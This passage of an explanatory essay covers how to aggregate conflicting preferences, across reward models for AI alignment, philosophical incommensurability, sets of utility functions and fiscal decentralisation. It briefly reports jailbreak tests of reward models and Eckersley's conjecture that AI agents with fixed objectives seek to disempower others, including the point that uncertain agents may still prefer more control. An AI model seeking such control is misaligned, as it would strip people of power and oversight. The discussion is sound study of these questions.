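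### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when one reward model learns from two conflicting standards. They used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for a model trained on both.

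Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the better of their two versions ranked the harmful answer higher only 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, close to the ordinary reward model's 68%. When they used average scores instead, the same version ranked the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did. So the improvement came from caution about disputed answers. That caution makes sense for jailbreaks, but it would also lower the ranking of information about the Pell Grant, which is disputed too.

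*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted rewards. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that prefer the first answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the dam and the two weirs, two rewards are enough. One, with a weight of 0.6, ranks the dam first and the leaky weir last. The other, with a weight of 0.4, ranks the weir first and the dam last.

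Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. The researchers built theirs one reward at a time, fitting each new reward to the remaining errors, and tested this method on four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated raters. Sets of two to four rewards predicted the split between raters more accurately than any single reward that always picks a side could, and the gains tapered off at about six rewards.

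That benchmark is easy to beat. If raters split 60–40, a reward that always picks a side has to predict 100–0, for a squared error of at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60–40 exactly. The set adds several coherent rankings, and a developer can train a separate language model on each. The developer could then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or choose a model at random in proportion to the weights.

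A calibrated set still contains no information about how strongly people hold their preferences. If the 40 raters who prefer the weir cared a hundred times as much as the other 60, the weights would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The rewards also don't have to match real groups of people, because many different populations can produce the same splits.

### Averaging weights for heart transplants

One function is much easier to learn when people agree on what to measure. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, asked people what they wanted from the American system for allocating donated hearts. Each question compared two sets of system-wide results, described by the same six measures. One option might give recipients more years of life but provide fewer transplants to disadvantaged patients. Respondents could choose either option or say the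 two were too close to call.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each. The researchers assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of the six measures, and averaged the weights:

| Measure | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
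| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels (less is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

They then trained an allocation policy to maximise this function and tested it in a simulation based on American records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score that an optimiser could have reached with advance data on which patients and hearts would arrive. Current policy achieved 66%. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the other five weights. All these scores are calculated using the averaged function, so they can't be used to judge whether it was the right function to maximise.

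Several conditions make a single function workable here. Everyone judges the same six measures and is assumed to want each to move in the same direction, so people disagree only about trade-offs. Each person also answers enough questions for the researchers to estimate that person's weights separately, whereas a reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons does not estimate individual weights. Finally, each measure runs from 0 to 1 and each person's weights add up to 1, which puts everyone's utilities on a common scale. Averaging the weights then gives the same ranking as adding up everyone's utilities. For example, if one person weights two measures at 0.6 and 0.4 and another weights them at 0.2 and 0.8, their utilities add up to twice the function with the average weights, 0.4 and 0.6.

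The weighted sum also limits the number of questions needed. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's utilities could be any function that rises with each measure, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people could grow exponentially with the number of measures. With weighted sums, they can guarantee an accurate estimate using a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of measures.

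The assumption fits people's answers fairly well. On ten extra questions per person, the estimated weights matched 76% of answers, or 80% when the researchers left out the ones people had called too close. Language models that also read the respondents' written explanations did no better. Still, the weights got one in five clear preferences wrong, and it is hard to say how many of these errors came from respondents' slips and how many from values that a weighted sum can't represent.

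Like other normalisations, this one depends on a choice, here the range each measure covers. Suppose one person gives two measures weights of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging their weights makes the first measure count 2.3 times as much as the second. If the researchers had let the second measure cover twice as wide a range and rescaled each person's weights to add up to 1, the first would count 2.7 times as much for the same changes in results, even though neither person's preferences had changed.

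The average also obscures a lot of disagreement. For patients who are hard to match biologically, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the average, so a few people must care about these patients much more than most do. The study also leaves out everyone who quit early, after about eight questions on average. Some may just have been bored, but anyone who refused to trade years of life against fairness, as many people in Ghana and Kenya refused to trade lives against cash, would have had no weights to average.

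## Leaving some comparisons undecided

A survey respondent who refuses to trade years of life against fairness may be confused or tired of the questions, but she may also be right that the two have no exchange rate. If she is right, a planner who assigns one makes a mistake that better surveys cannot correct. The planner might do better to leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Values with no common measure

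Isaiah Berlin thought fundamental values such as justice and mercy are incompatible, because nobody can fully achieve one without losing some of the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) reports in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that he used this idea against political ideologies built around a single value. But conflict alone is no objection to a utilitarian sum, because adding utilities is meant to settle conflicts such as whether Upper gets its dam or Lower keeps a free river.

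Chang distinguishes conflict from incommensurability, where no unit measures both values, and from incomparability, where no ranking of any kind holds between options. Missing units matter little in decision theory, because if a person can rank every lottery and meets the other von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, we can derive a unit from their choices. But a person who can't rank some options has no utility function.

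Joseph Raz argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Suppose a stranger offers a woman a large sum to leave her husband for a month, and she is indignant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Raz thought certain relationships require people to believe that companionship and money cannot be compared. He rejected the view that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that if two things are incomparable, neither ranks above the other, yet people who won't sell a friendship seem to rank it above the money. If she is right, many refusals, perhaps including some of those in Ghana and Kenya, express a very strong ranking.

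### The small-improvement argument

Raz's other example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument goes like this:

1. Neither career is better for her than the other.
2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, which contradicts step 3.
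5. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good either.

In the river example, the plain sum gives the dam and no dam the same total. If the two options were exactly equal, one extra megawatt for Upper would make the dam better. Anyone who finds it absurd that one megawatt could settle the dispute doesn't think the options are exactly equal.

One might object that one career is better and she just doesn't know which. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, which *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes in detail. The chooser has tasted both, and all that matters is how tasty she finds them. She may still find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that. It is hard to see what fact she could be missing. This answer works less well for a planner. Nobody has been both Upper and Lower,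 so the planner may well not know which town has more at stake.

John Broome attributes some undecided comparisons to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better of two careers.

Broome also argues that if "better than" is vague, no options can be definitely unranked. If law and music start out definitely unranked and the lawyer's salary rises a dollar at a time until law is clearly better, no single dollar seems to make the difference. At some salaries, then, it should be neither true nor false that law is better, but plainly false that music is. Broome holds that when it is false that one option is better but not false that the other is, the other is better. Law would then be better at all those salaries, and there would be no borderline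 cases. Since he thinks there must be borderline cases, he rejects the assumption that the careers were definitely unranked at the start.

His principle is the weak point, and other philosophers have published several counterexamples to it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also presents a model that allows both phenomena. But the small-improvement argument does not prove that options are definitely unranked either. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that vague comparisons would produce the same pattern of judgments.

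Chang thinks the careers are comparable after all, through a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". To compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, she considers a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the last. The series ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so we can work back along the series and conclude that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is a vague word. If so, Chang's reasoning fails for the same reason as the argument that removing one grain at a time can never destroy a heap.

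A planner can proceed without settling this dispute, though the answer affects what she should do next. If she can't rank two towns because she lacks information, more research may help. If the comparison is vague or the options are on a par, she could know everything about both towns and still have no ranking.

### Sets of utility functions

An incomplete ranking can have a precise mathematical form. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out expected utility theory without the completeness condition. Their model, as Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe it, replaces the single utility function with a set *U*:

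*x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*.

Option *x* is better than option *y* if every utility function *u* in the set gives *x* at least as high a value as *y*, and at least one gives it a higher value. If some functions give *x* the higher value and others give it to *y*, the two options are unranked. When the options are lotteries, *u*(*x*) is the expected utility of *x*.

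On the river, each possible weight for Upper, with the rest going to Lower, gives the planner one function. A range of weights therefore gives a range of scores:

| Upper's weight | Dam | Weir | No dam | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 to 6 | 4 | 4 to 6 | Weir is worst, the others are unranked |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 5.5 to 7 | 4 | 3 to 4.5 | Dam is best |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 to 7 | 4 | 3 to 7 | All three are unranked |

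If the planner knows only that the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, she can reject the weir but can't choose between the dam and no dam. As in the small-improvement argument, improving the dam so that Upper gets 10.5 doesn't settle the choice, because at a weight of 0.4 the dam then scores 4.2 and no dam scores 6. Upper's utility from the dam would have to reach 15 before the dam was at least as good at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If she knows that the weight is between 0.55 and 0.7, she can choose the dam without knowing the exact weight.

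The ranges alone are not enough to rank the options. The improved dam's range of 4.2 to 6.3 overlaps with the ordinary dam's range of 4 to 6, yet the improved dam scores higher at every weight. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent options that are on a par.

Under the widest range of weights in the table, the weir becomes an option again. It beats the dam when the weight is below 0.4 and beats the no-dam option when the weight is above 0.6, so neither alternative is better across the whole range. But no single weight ranks the weir first. A planner may build it if she allows any option that isn't worse than another, but not if she requires some utility function in her set to rank her choice first.

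### Nero and the other Romans

In the early 1970s, Amartya Sen applied this idea to comparisons between people, an approach known as partial comparability. He asked whether Nero gained more welfare when Rome burned than all the other Romans lost. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains that Sen's planner adds up weighted utilities but knows the weights only roughly. She ranks one outcome above another when it has the higher total under every acceptable set of weights.

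Suppose Nero gained 10 units of utility from the fire and 100,000 other Romans lost 1 each. The planner gives the other Romans' units equal weight, but she knows only that one of Nero's units is worth between a thousandth and a thousand times one of theirs. His gain is worth at most 10,000 of their units, and they lost 100,000, so the fire was bad at every exchange rate in that range. She could not conclude this from the Pareto principle alone, because Nero was better off.

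Pivato thinks people already make rough comparisons between minds whenever they compare their past and future selves. Someone who recalls becoming happier after leaving a job compares two states of mind, and someone deciding whether to have therapy compares herself with the person she might become. Pivato adds that rough comparisons are enough to justify disaster relief, or quarantining a few people to protect millions. They are less useful when two towns have similar amounts at stake, as Upper and Lower may.

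A planner can sometimes find a single best division of goods even when people's preferences are incomplete. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people who can't say how different groups of goods trade off, and a planner who can still compare people's gains within each group. Suppose the towns must share ten units of medicine and ten of fish. The planner judges that *x* units of medicine do 2√*x* of good in Upper and √*x* in Lower, and that fish do the reverse. The best division gives Upper eight units of medicine and two of fish, whatever medicine is worth relative to fish. Mandler proves that there is a single best division whenever the benefit of each group of goods doesn't depend on the others and each extra unit adds less benefit than the last.

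This works because the quantities are fixed. If the planner could spend money on either medicine or fish, she would need to know how they compare. She still has to compare the two towns' gains from medicine, and Mandler accepts that his method doesn't make this easier.

### Combining undecided preferences

The Pareto principle needs more careful wording when people are undecided. The version used so far is that *y* is better than *x* if somebody prefers *y* and nobody prefers *x*. Suppose three towns each like a large turbine more than a small one but can't rank either against a fishery:

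| Plan | Upper | Lower | Third town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large turbine | Fishery | Small turbine |
| B | Small turbine | Large turbine | Fishery |
| C | Fishery | Small turbine | Large turbine |

Upper prefers A to B and nobody prefers B, so A is better. By the same reasoning, B is better than C and C is better than A. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that "not worse" versions of the principle produce such cycles and are therefore false. The safe version requires *y* to be better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

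Harsanyi's theorem also has a version for people who leave some comparisons undecided. In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon proved that if each person has a set of utility functions, the Pareto principle makes each of the planner's functions a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. Like Harsanyi's theorem, theirs doesn't determine the weights.

Kurata and Nakamura point out that this allows the planner to rank plans that the people she represents cannot. Suppose everyone in both towns accepts any weight on electricity between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on fish. If one plan provides 10 units of electricity and another provides 10 of fish, nobody can rank them. The planner could still adopt a weight of 0.69 and prefer the electricity.

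They therefore add a principle called Pareto*. If nobody thinks *x* is at least as good as *y*, the planner must not think so either. They prove that she must then have a function for every combination of people's functions, provided everyone is sure that some outcome is better than some other. If Upper is torn between two functions and Lower between two others, she needs a weighted sum for each of the four combinations. When everyone has the same set of functions, the two principles together require her to have that set too, so in the example she must keep the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7.

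The principle works badly when people are unsure about facts. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians with opposite ideologies considering a reform. Ann gets 30 from the reform in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and Bob gets the reverse. Both get 0 from the status quo, and both think the chance of Ann's good state could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, and Bob expects the same at 20%. Neither is willing to call the status quo at least as good as the reform, so under Pareto* the planner can't either, even though the reform gives them an average utility of −20 in both states and the status quo gives them 0.

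As in the duel, they agree for opposite reasons, but this time they have the same beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes differ enough, a planner who follows Pareto* can count more than one person's tastes only if those people all assign the same precise probability to each event. They get a workable rule by applying the principle only where people's tastes agree.

### Machines without a utility function

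Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares worlds that contain different numbers of people. One of his examples, with numbers added, compares four worlds:

- World 1 has a thousand people with a welfare of 100.
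- World 2 has those thousand at 101 and a million more at 1. It seems no worse than World 1, since the original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living.
- World 3 has the same number of people as World 2, all at 2. It seems at least as good as World 2, because it is equal and nearly everyone is better off.
- World 4 has the same number of people as World 3, all at 3, so it is better than World 3.

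Many people also think that World 1, where everyone flourishes, is at least as good as World 4, where lives are barely worth living. These four judgments form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy them all.

Eckersley considers leaving some of the judgments undecided instead of rejecting one, and shows that at least two in any such cycle must be left undecided. If the system is unsure only how Worlds 1 and 4 compare, the other three judgments still settle the question by implying that World 4 is better. If it is also unsure how Worlds 2 and 3 compare, the remaining judgments no longer imply this, and the contradiction disappears. This theorem also applies to the cycles that majority voting can produce.

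He proves a related result for systems that assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. With *n* conditions, at least one must have a violation probability of 1/*n* or more, which is 25% for these four worlds. Learning the ranking from human choices would not avoid the problem, because the people who train the system have the same conflicting intuitions.

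The theorems don't prove that a system should be undecided. Some philosophers reject one of the judgments, for example by accepting that World 4 is better than World 1. Eckersley replies that building any such choice into a powerful system would be irresponsible while people disagree about it. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it depends on that disagreement rather than on the theorems.

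He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture. The second may be false if every utility function in an agent's set ranks having more control above having less, because the agent would then prefer more control even if it were unsure about everything else.

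Goodman argues that parity makes some choices impossible for AI, because machine learning needs an objective that reduces every result to one number. This seems too strong, because a program can store a set of utility functions and report when they rank the options differently. But it still needs some rule for what to do next.

### Acting without a ranking

Sen thought a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. Chang also requires the chosen option to be better than the alternatives, equally good, or on a par with them. She thinks no choice between truly incomparable options can be objectively rational. Yet the towns need a decision, and Eckersley admits that none of the ways of making one is ideal.

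Refusing to act is not neutral here. If the planner does nothing, there is no dam, which is Lower's favourite option.

Eckersley suggests that a system take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, a system that gave building a dam a 55% chance of being better than not building it would ask, because the gap between 55% and 45% is only 10 points. Asking helps if the supervisors know more than the system or have the authority to decide. If they are just as undecided, the problem remains unsolved.

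Choosing at random spreads the losses over many decisions, so that the same value is not sacrificed every time, but this argument does not apply to a single decision, such as one about a dam.

The planner could also be cautious about the weights. She might look at each option's lowest score across all the weights she accepts, or at its largest shortfall from whatever is best at a given weight. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the results are:

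| Option | Lowest score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 3 | 4 |
| Weir | 4 | 3 |
| No dam | 3 | 4 |
| Coin toss between dam and no dam | 5 | 2 |

Without the coin toss, both rules select the weir. But the lowest score depends on where the planner puts each town's zero. If she adds 10 to all of Lower's utilities, the dam's lowest score becomes 10 and the weir's becomes 7. The shortfalls stay the same, though they can change if someone proposes another option. Both rules also give every option a single number, so either rule gives the planner a complete ranking again.

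Risk creates another puzzle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare introduced in 2010. Suppose the planner accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.6 and is choosing between two gambles on the same coin toss. The first produces an improved dam (10.5, 0) on heads and an improved free river (0, 10.5) on tails. The second produces the ordinary free river on heads and the ordinary dam on tails. At every weight, the first is worth 5.25 and the second 5, so under the model with sets of functions, she should prefer the first. Yet whichever side the coin lands on, she can't say that the first gamble gave the better result, so someone who cares only about how things turn out may wonder why she should prefer it.

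### Losing by small steps

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose people to sure losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trades a musical career for a legal one, trades that for a slightly worse musical career, and then pays to return to the first. Each step seems justified, but she ends up back where she started, with less money.

The same can happen on the river. Suppose a planner who accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.6 has approved the improved dam. She can't rank it against no dam, so she may switch to no dam. She can't rank no dam against the ordinary dam either, so she may then switch to the ordinary dam. Every function in her set ranks the ordinary dam below the improved one, so she would pay to switch back.

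The undecided planner is only permitted to switch, whereas someone with cyclic preferences prefers every switch and so has a reason to make it. The planner will never lose this way if she switches only to options better than what she has, though that rule favours whichever town benefits from the existing plan.

She could instead refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up. After switching from the improved dam to no dam, she would turn down the ordinary dam. Broome similarly argues that a person who chooses law over a musical career has also chosen it over any worse musical career. He allows her to change her mind later, even if that leaves her worse off, as long as she disowns the earlier choice. Chang reaches a similar result by arguing that committing to one of two options on a par can create new reasons to stay with it.

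These replies answer the claim that undecided people must lose money, but they make the outcome depend on which options came earlier. Suppose the planner starts with the improved dam, switches to the ordinary free river and then refuses the ordinary dam. If she had started with the improved free river, she could have switched to the ordinary dam and then refused the ordinary free river. No single utility function for the options fits both sequences. Her values are the same in both, so whoever controls the order of the proposals has some control over which town gets the outcome it wants.

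## Deciding separately in each place

Upper and Lower have to argue about the dam because nobody can dam the river for one town and leave it free for the other. But governments can provide most things, such as libraries and bus services, separately in each town. A planner who can't decide whose values should prevail could then let each town follow its own.

### Oates's theorem

The economist Wallace Oates made the classic argument for deciding separately in each place with his 1972 decentralisation theorem. The theorem, as quoted in Lockwood's *Fiscal Decentralization* (2005), assumes that providing a service centrally saves no money and that the service in one place doesn't affect people elsewhere. If both conditions hold, giving each place its own Pareto-efficient level of the service produces at least as much welfare as any single level for everyone, and typically more.

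Suppose Upper wants 2 buses an hour and Lower wants 8, and each town's loss is the square of the difference between what it wants and what it gets. A common level of 5 gives each town a loss of 3² = 9, or 18 in total, and any other common level gives a larger total. If each town chooses for itself, the loss is 0. A common service is therefore better only if running two separate services adds more than 18 in costs, measured in the same units as the loss. If the towns wanted 4 and 6 buses instead, the total loss from sharing 5 would be only 2, and they might save more than that by sharing a depot.

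The theorem compares local choice only with a uniform level. A planner who knew what the towns wanted could run 2 buses in Upper and 8 in Lower herself. Economists often assume she can't, on the grounds that local governments know more about what their residents want. Lockwood replies that central governments often know a good deal and do vary their spending between places. In the United States, for example, small states with more members of Congress per resident receive more money per resident for earmarked projects.

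He thinks politics is probably the more important reason why central governments serve local preferences badly. In one example, three regions each have a possible project and would share all costs equally. The first two projects are each worth 1 to their regions and cost 1.1 and 1.2. The third is worth 2 and costs 1.3, so it is the only one worth building. But if the first two regions vote together for their own projects, each pays a third of the combined cost of 2.3, or about 0.77, for a project worth 1 to it. Under the voting procedure Lockwood studied, the legislature builds those two. If each region had to pay for its own project, only the third would go ahead.

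Even a legislature that maximises its members' total utility can provide too much of a service. Lockwood describes a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which two regions split all costs equally. Voters then gain by electing a delegate who wants the service more than they do, because the other region pays half the bill. If each region's service affects only its own residents, the median voter in each region picks a delegate who values the service twice as much as she does, and both regions end up with twice the efficient level.

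### When one town's choice affects the other

Suppose people also ride the other town's buses, so that each extra bus an hour in one town is worth *s* to the other. Economists call this a spillover. Each town ignores this benefit when choosing alone, so they still choose 2 and 8. The best plan would add *s*/2 buses in each town, because beyond that point another bus would harm the town more than it would benefit its neighbour.

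Compared with this plan, local choice loses *s*²/2. The best uniform level, which is now 5 + *s*/2, still loses 18.

| Value of a bus to the other town (*s*) | Loss from local choice | Loss from a uniform level | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | Local |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | Local |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| 8 | 32 | 18 | Uniform |

The result reverses when *s* is above 6. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, report that Besley and Coate found a similar threshold in their own model. However, Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, shows that stronger spillovers can narrow the difference in welfare between the two systems.

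Oates's remedy for spillovers was a matching grant, which adds to whatever a town spends. If the central government pays each town *s* per bus, Upper chooses 2 + *s*/2 and Lower chooses 8 + *s*/2, as in the best plan. The planner needs to know how much one town's buses are worth to the other, but not how many buses either town wants.

### Moving to a place that suits you

So far each town has had a single preference. If half the residents of each town want 2 buses and half want 8, both towns may settle on 5, and local choice gains nothing. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people could solve this problem by moving. If everyone who wants 2 buses lives in Upper and everyone who wants 8 lives in Lower, each town can satisfy all its residents.

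Freedom to move doesn't guarantee efficient sorting. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which people move freely and towns decide by majority vote, yet some towns stay mixed and are the wrong size. Later theorists obtained efficient sorting by adding competing developers, who set up communities and charge people to join. Agrawal and colleagues consider that arrangement generally unrealistic but useful as a benchmark.

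The evidence that people sort themselves into communities is mixed. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf reasoned in 2003 that sorting should make communities less alike over time, but found that communities had become more alike. One possible reason is that employers need workers to live near one another even when those workers want different public services. In support of sorting, a 1981 study found that incomes varied less within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts to choose from, and Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh found in 2008 that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen.

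The last two findings are weak evidence about people's values. People with the same income can disagree about what matters, and nearly everyone prefers less pollution, so people may be choosing where to live based on what they can afford.

There is better evidence that local governments respond to their existing residents. After a 1994 reform gave Bolivian localities larger grants and more control over investment, their spending changed in line with local needs. When Norway relaxed its rules on how localities divided their grants between services, spending began to reflect local demand. In Uganda and the Philippines, households' priorities were correlated with those of local officials but not with those of provincial officials. In 2005, Lockwood was surprised by how few such tests existed. Need is also an imperfect guide to preference, since a town that needs a clinic may prefer a stadium.

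Even a government that provides exactly what its average resident wants will not suit residents who want something else. Suppose people's wishes for a public service vary between countries as little as patience does in the Global Preferences Survey. If each person's loss is the squared distance between the level they want and the level they get, setting the service at each country's average instead of at one world level would remove only about a tenth of the total loss.

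### Many policies under one standard

Oates's theorem is not an argument against utilitarianism. The loss of 18 is the sum of Upper's 9 and Lower's 9, and Lockwood counts one system as more efficient than another when it produces a higher sum of utilities. A planner who maximised that sum would judge both towns by the same standard but choose a different policy for each: 2 buses for Upper and 8 for Lower.

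Deciding separately in each town sometimes removes the need to find a common scale for their utilities. If the towns don't affect each other and separate services cost no more, each town can have the level of service it likes best, and that outcome is best however their utilities are weighted against each other.

But the exchange rate matters again if separate services cost more. If one of Upper's units is worth two of Lower's, the best common level is 4, with a total loss of 2 × 4 + 16 = 24 in Lower's units. If separate services cost an extra 20 in those units, the towns should run their own buses, but with the same extra cost and an exchange rate of one to one, they should share.

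### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also reject the single standard in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They argue that much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values.

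Leibo and colleagues drop the assumption of convergence and treat disagreement as permanent. They compare this to replacing Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which gives a different but consistent geometry that works better on a sphere. They point out that many disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think.

On their account, societies hold together through norms, institutions and negotiation. Strangers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws. People accept a judge's ruling against them because they think the process was valid, or because the state will enforce it. People can disagree about what is good as long as they share an understanding of what is appropriate in a courtroom or on a road. The "quilt" in the title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing many different pieces of cloth together.

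In AI, this resembles local provision. A system that helps comedians write jokes should follow different norms from one that answers a company's technical questions, and communities should be able to shape the systems they use. In the version they posted online, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the provider of a general model could keep basic safety rules while other developers adapt the model to particular settings. The provider would still have to choose those basic rules for everyone. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also treats alignment as a matter of governance, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

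Oates's method can measure what two towns lose by sharing a bus service. Leibo and colleagues have no total to maximise, and they judge arrangements largely by whether they prevent destructive conflict. This avoids the need for an exchange rate, but it gives little guidance when several options would all prevent such conflict, as the dam, the weir and no dam might.

Leibo and colleagues' essay mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In the online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that the people it criticizes had never assumed agreement on values. According to this reader, the AI would act where people's values are coherent, without forcing them to agree elsewhere.

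Leibo and colleagues answered that somebody has to judge where values are coherent. In their theory, norms and institutions shape what people value, and people inside a culture find it very hard to tell which of their moral rules other cultures share. Values that the AI's builders consider common ground could therefore look like an imposition to everyone else. This is a good reason to distrust the builders' intuitions, but evidence from other cultures can help. For example, players of the Moral Machine game in many countries tended to spare the larger group.

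Another reader thought that some practices are moral atrocities "full stop", and wanted to oppose communities that consider such practices essential to their culture, not compromise with them. Leibo and colleagues deny that their view means "anything goes". They accept rules against extreme acts such as war crimes, but defend these rules as practical protections for coexistence, without claiming they are timeless truths.

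This defence is weakest where cruelty is stable. Suppose a town mistreats a small group that is too weak to resist, and no neighbouring town objects. Coexistence is not obviously at risk, so it is unclear what grounds Leibo and colleagues would have for intervening. A utilitarian could object simply because the victims suffer.

### Minorities and people who cannot leave

Local choice can make things worse for people who disagree with most of their neighbours. Suppose two towns, Upper and Lower, have 100 residents each. In Upper, 90 want 2 buses and 10 want 8, and in Lower the numbers are reversed. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the number of buses they want and the number they get. With a common level of 5, everyone loses 9, for a total of 1,800. If each town's majority decides, 180 people lose nothing and 20 lose 36 each, for a total of 720. Local choice cuts the total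 loss by 60% but makes the largest individual loss four times as big. It is therefore the better option when losses are simply added up, but not under maximin, which ranks options by how the worst-off person fares.

Letting each place decide for itself can harm local minorities. Many American states and towns once ran separate schools for Black and white children, with the support of local white majorities. The Supreme Court ruled against this in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and the federal government enforced desegregation. Leibo and colleagues mention this as a case where government power made people obey a law they disliked. Leaving the matter to local majorities would have kept Black children in segregated schools.

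In Tiebout's model, unhappy residents move. Someone in the minority in Upper would gain 36 by moving to Lower, but she will stay if the burden of moving is greater than that. The burden may be far greater for people with little money or with relatives to look after, and children don't choose where they live. A planner therefore can't assume that people who stay accept the local policy.

Places differ in how much they want to help the poor, but making it easier to move can also lead states to offer less than their residents think is right. States may fear that raising taxes to pay for generous benefits will drive away rich residents and attract poor ones. Agrawal and colleagues report that most studies from before the American welfare reforms of the 1990s found that poor people moved for higher benefits. In theory, matching grants can correct this problem too, by covering part of what each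 state spends on benefits.

A central government can also set a minimum and let each place add to it. *Tobin Meets Oates* finds that, when people care about how much of a service others receive, this system is the most efficient of those it considers for a relevant range of such preferences. In the bus example, a minimum of 4 would cut the loss of each person in Upper's minority from 36 to 16, and would add 4 to the loss of each person in Upper's majority. It would not help the 10 people in Lower who want fewer buses. Somebody also has to choose the minimum, which is a single policy for every place.

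### Decisions that cannot be divided

The towns can't decide on the dam separately, because they share one river. If the site is in Upper and Upper decides alone, it builds the dam and Lower gets 0. If Lower has a veto, it blocks the dam. Giving one town the right to decide is in effect choosing between the two. A single government for the whole valley would have to weigh the towns' interests against each other, which would require one of the rules that local choice was supposed to make unnecessary.

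The towns could try to negotiate. Lockwood notes that the usual argument about spillovers assumes that neighbouring governments can't bargain their way to a better result, or that doing so would cost too much. Suppose the dam is worth $8 million to Upper, and Lower would put up with it for $2 million. If Upper pays Lower $5 million, both towns are $3 million better off than with no dam. Because Upper actually pays, which the Kaldor-Hicks principle doesn't require, both towns can agree to the deal without comparing their utilities.

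This deal depends on Lower's right to refuse. If Upper could build without permission, it wouldn't need to pay, and Lower would have to offer more than $8 million to stop it. Bargaining, like the Nash product, needs a starting point, which the towns can't choose separately.

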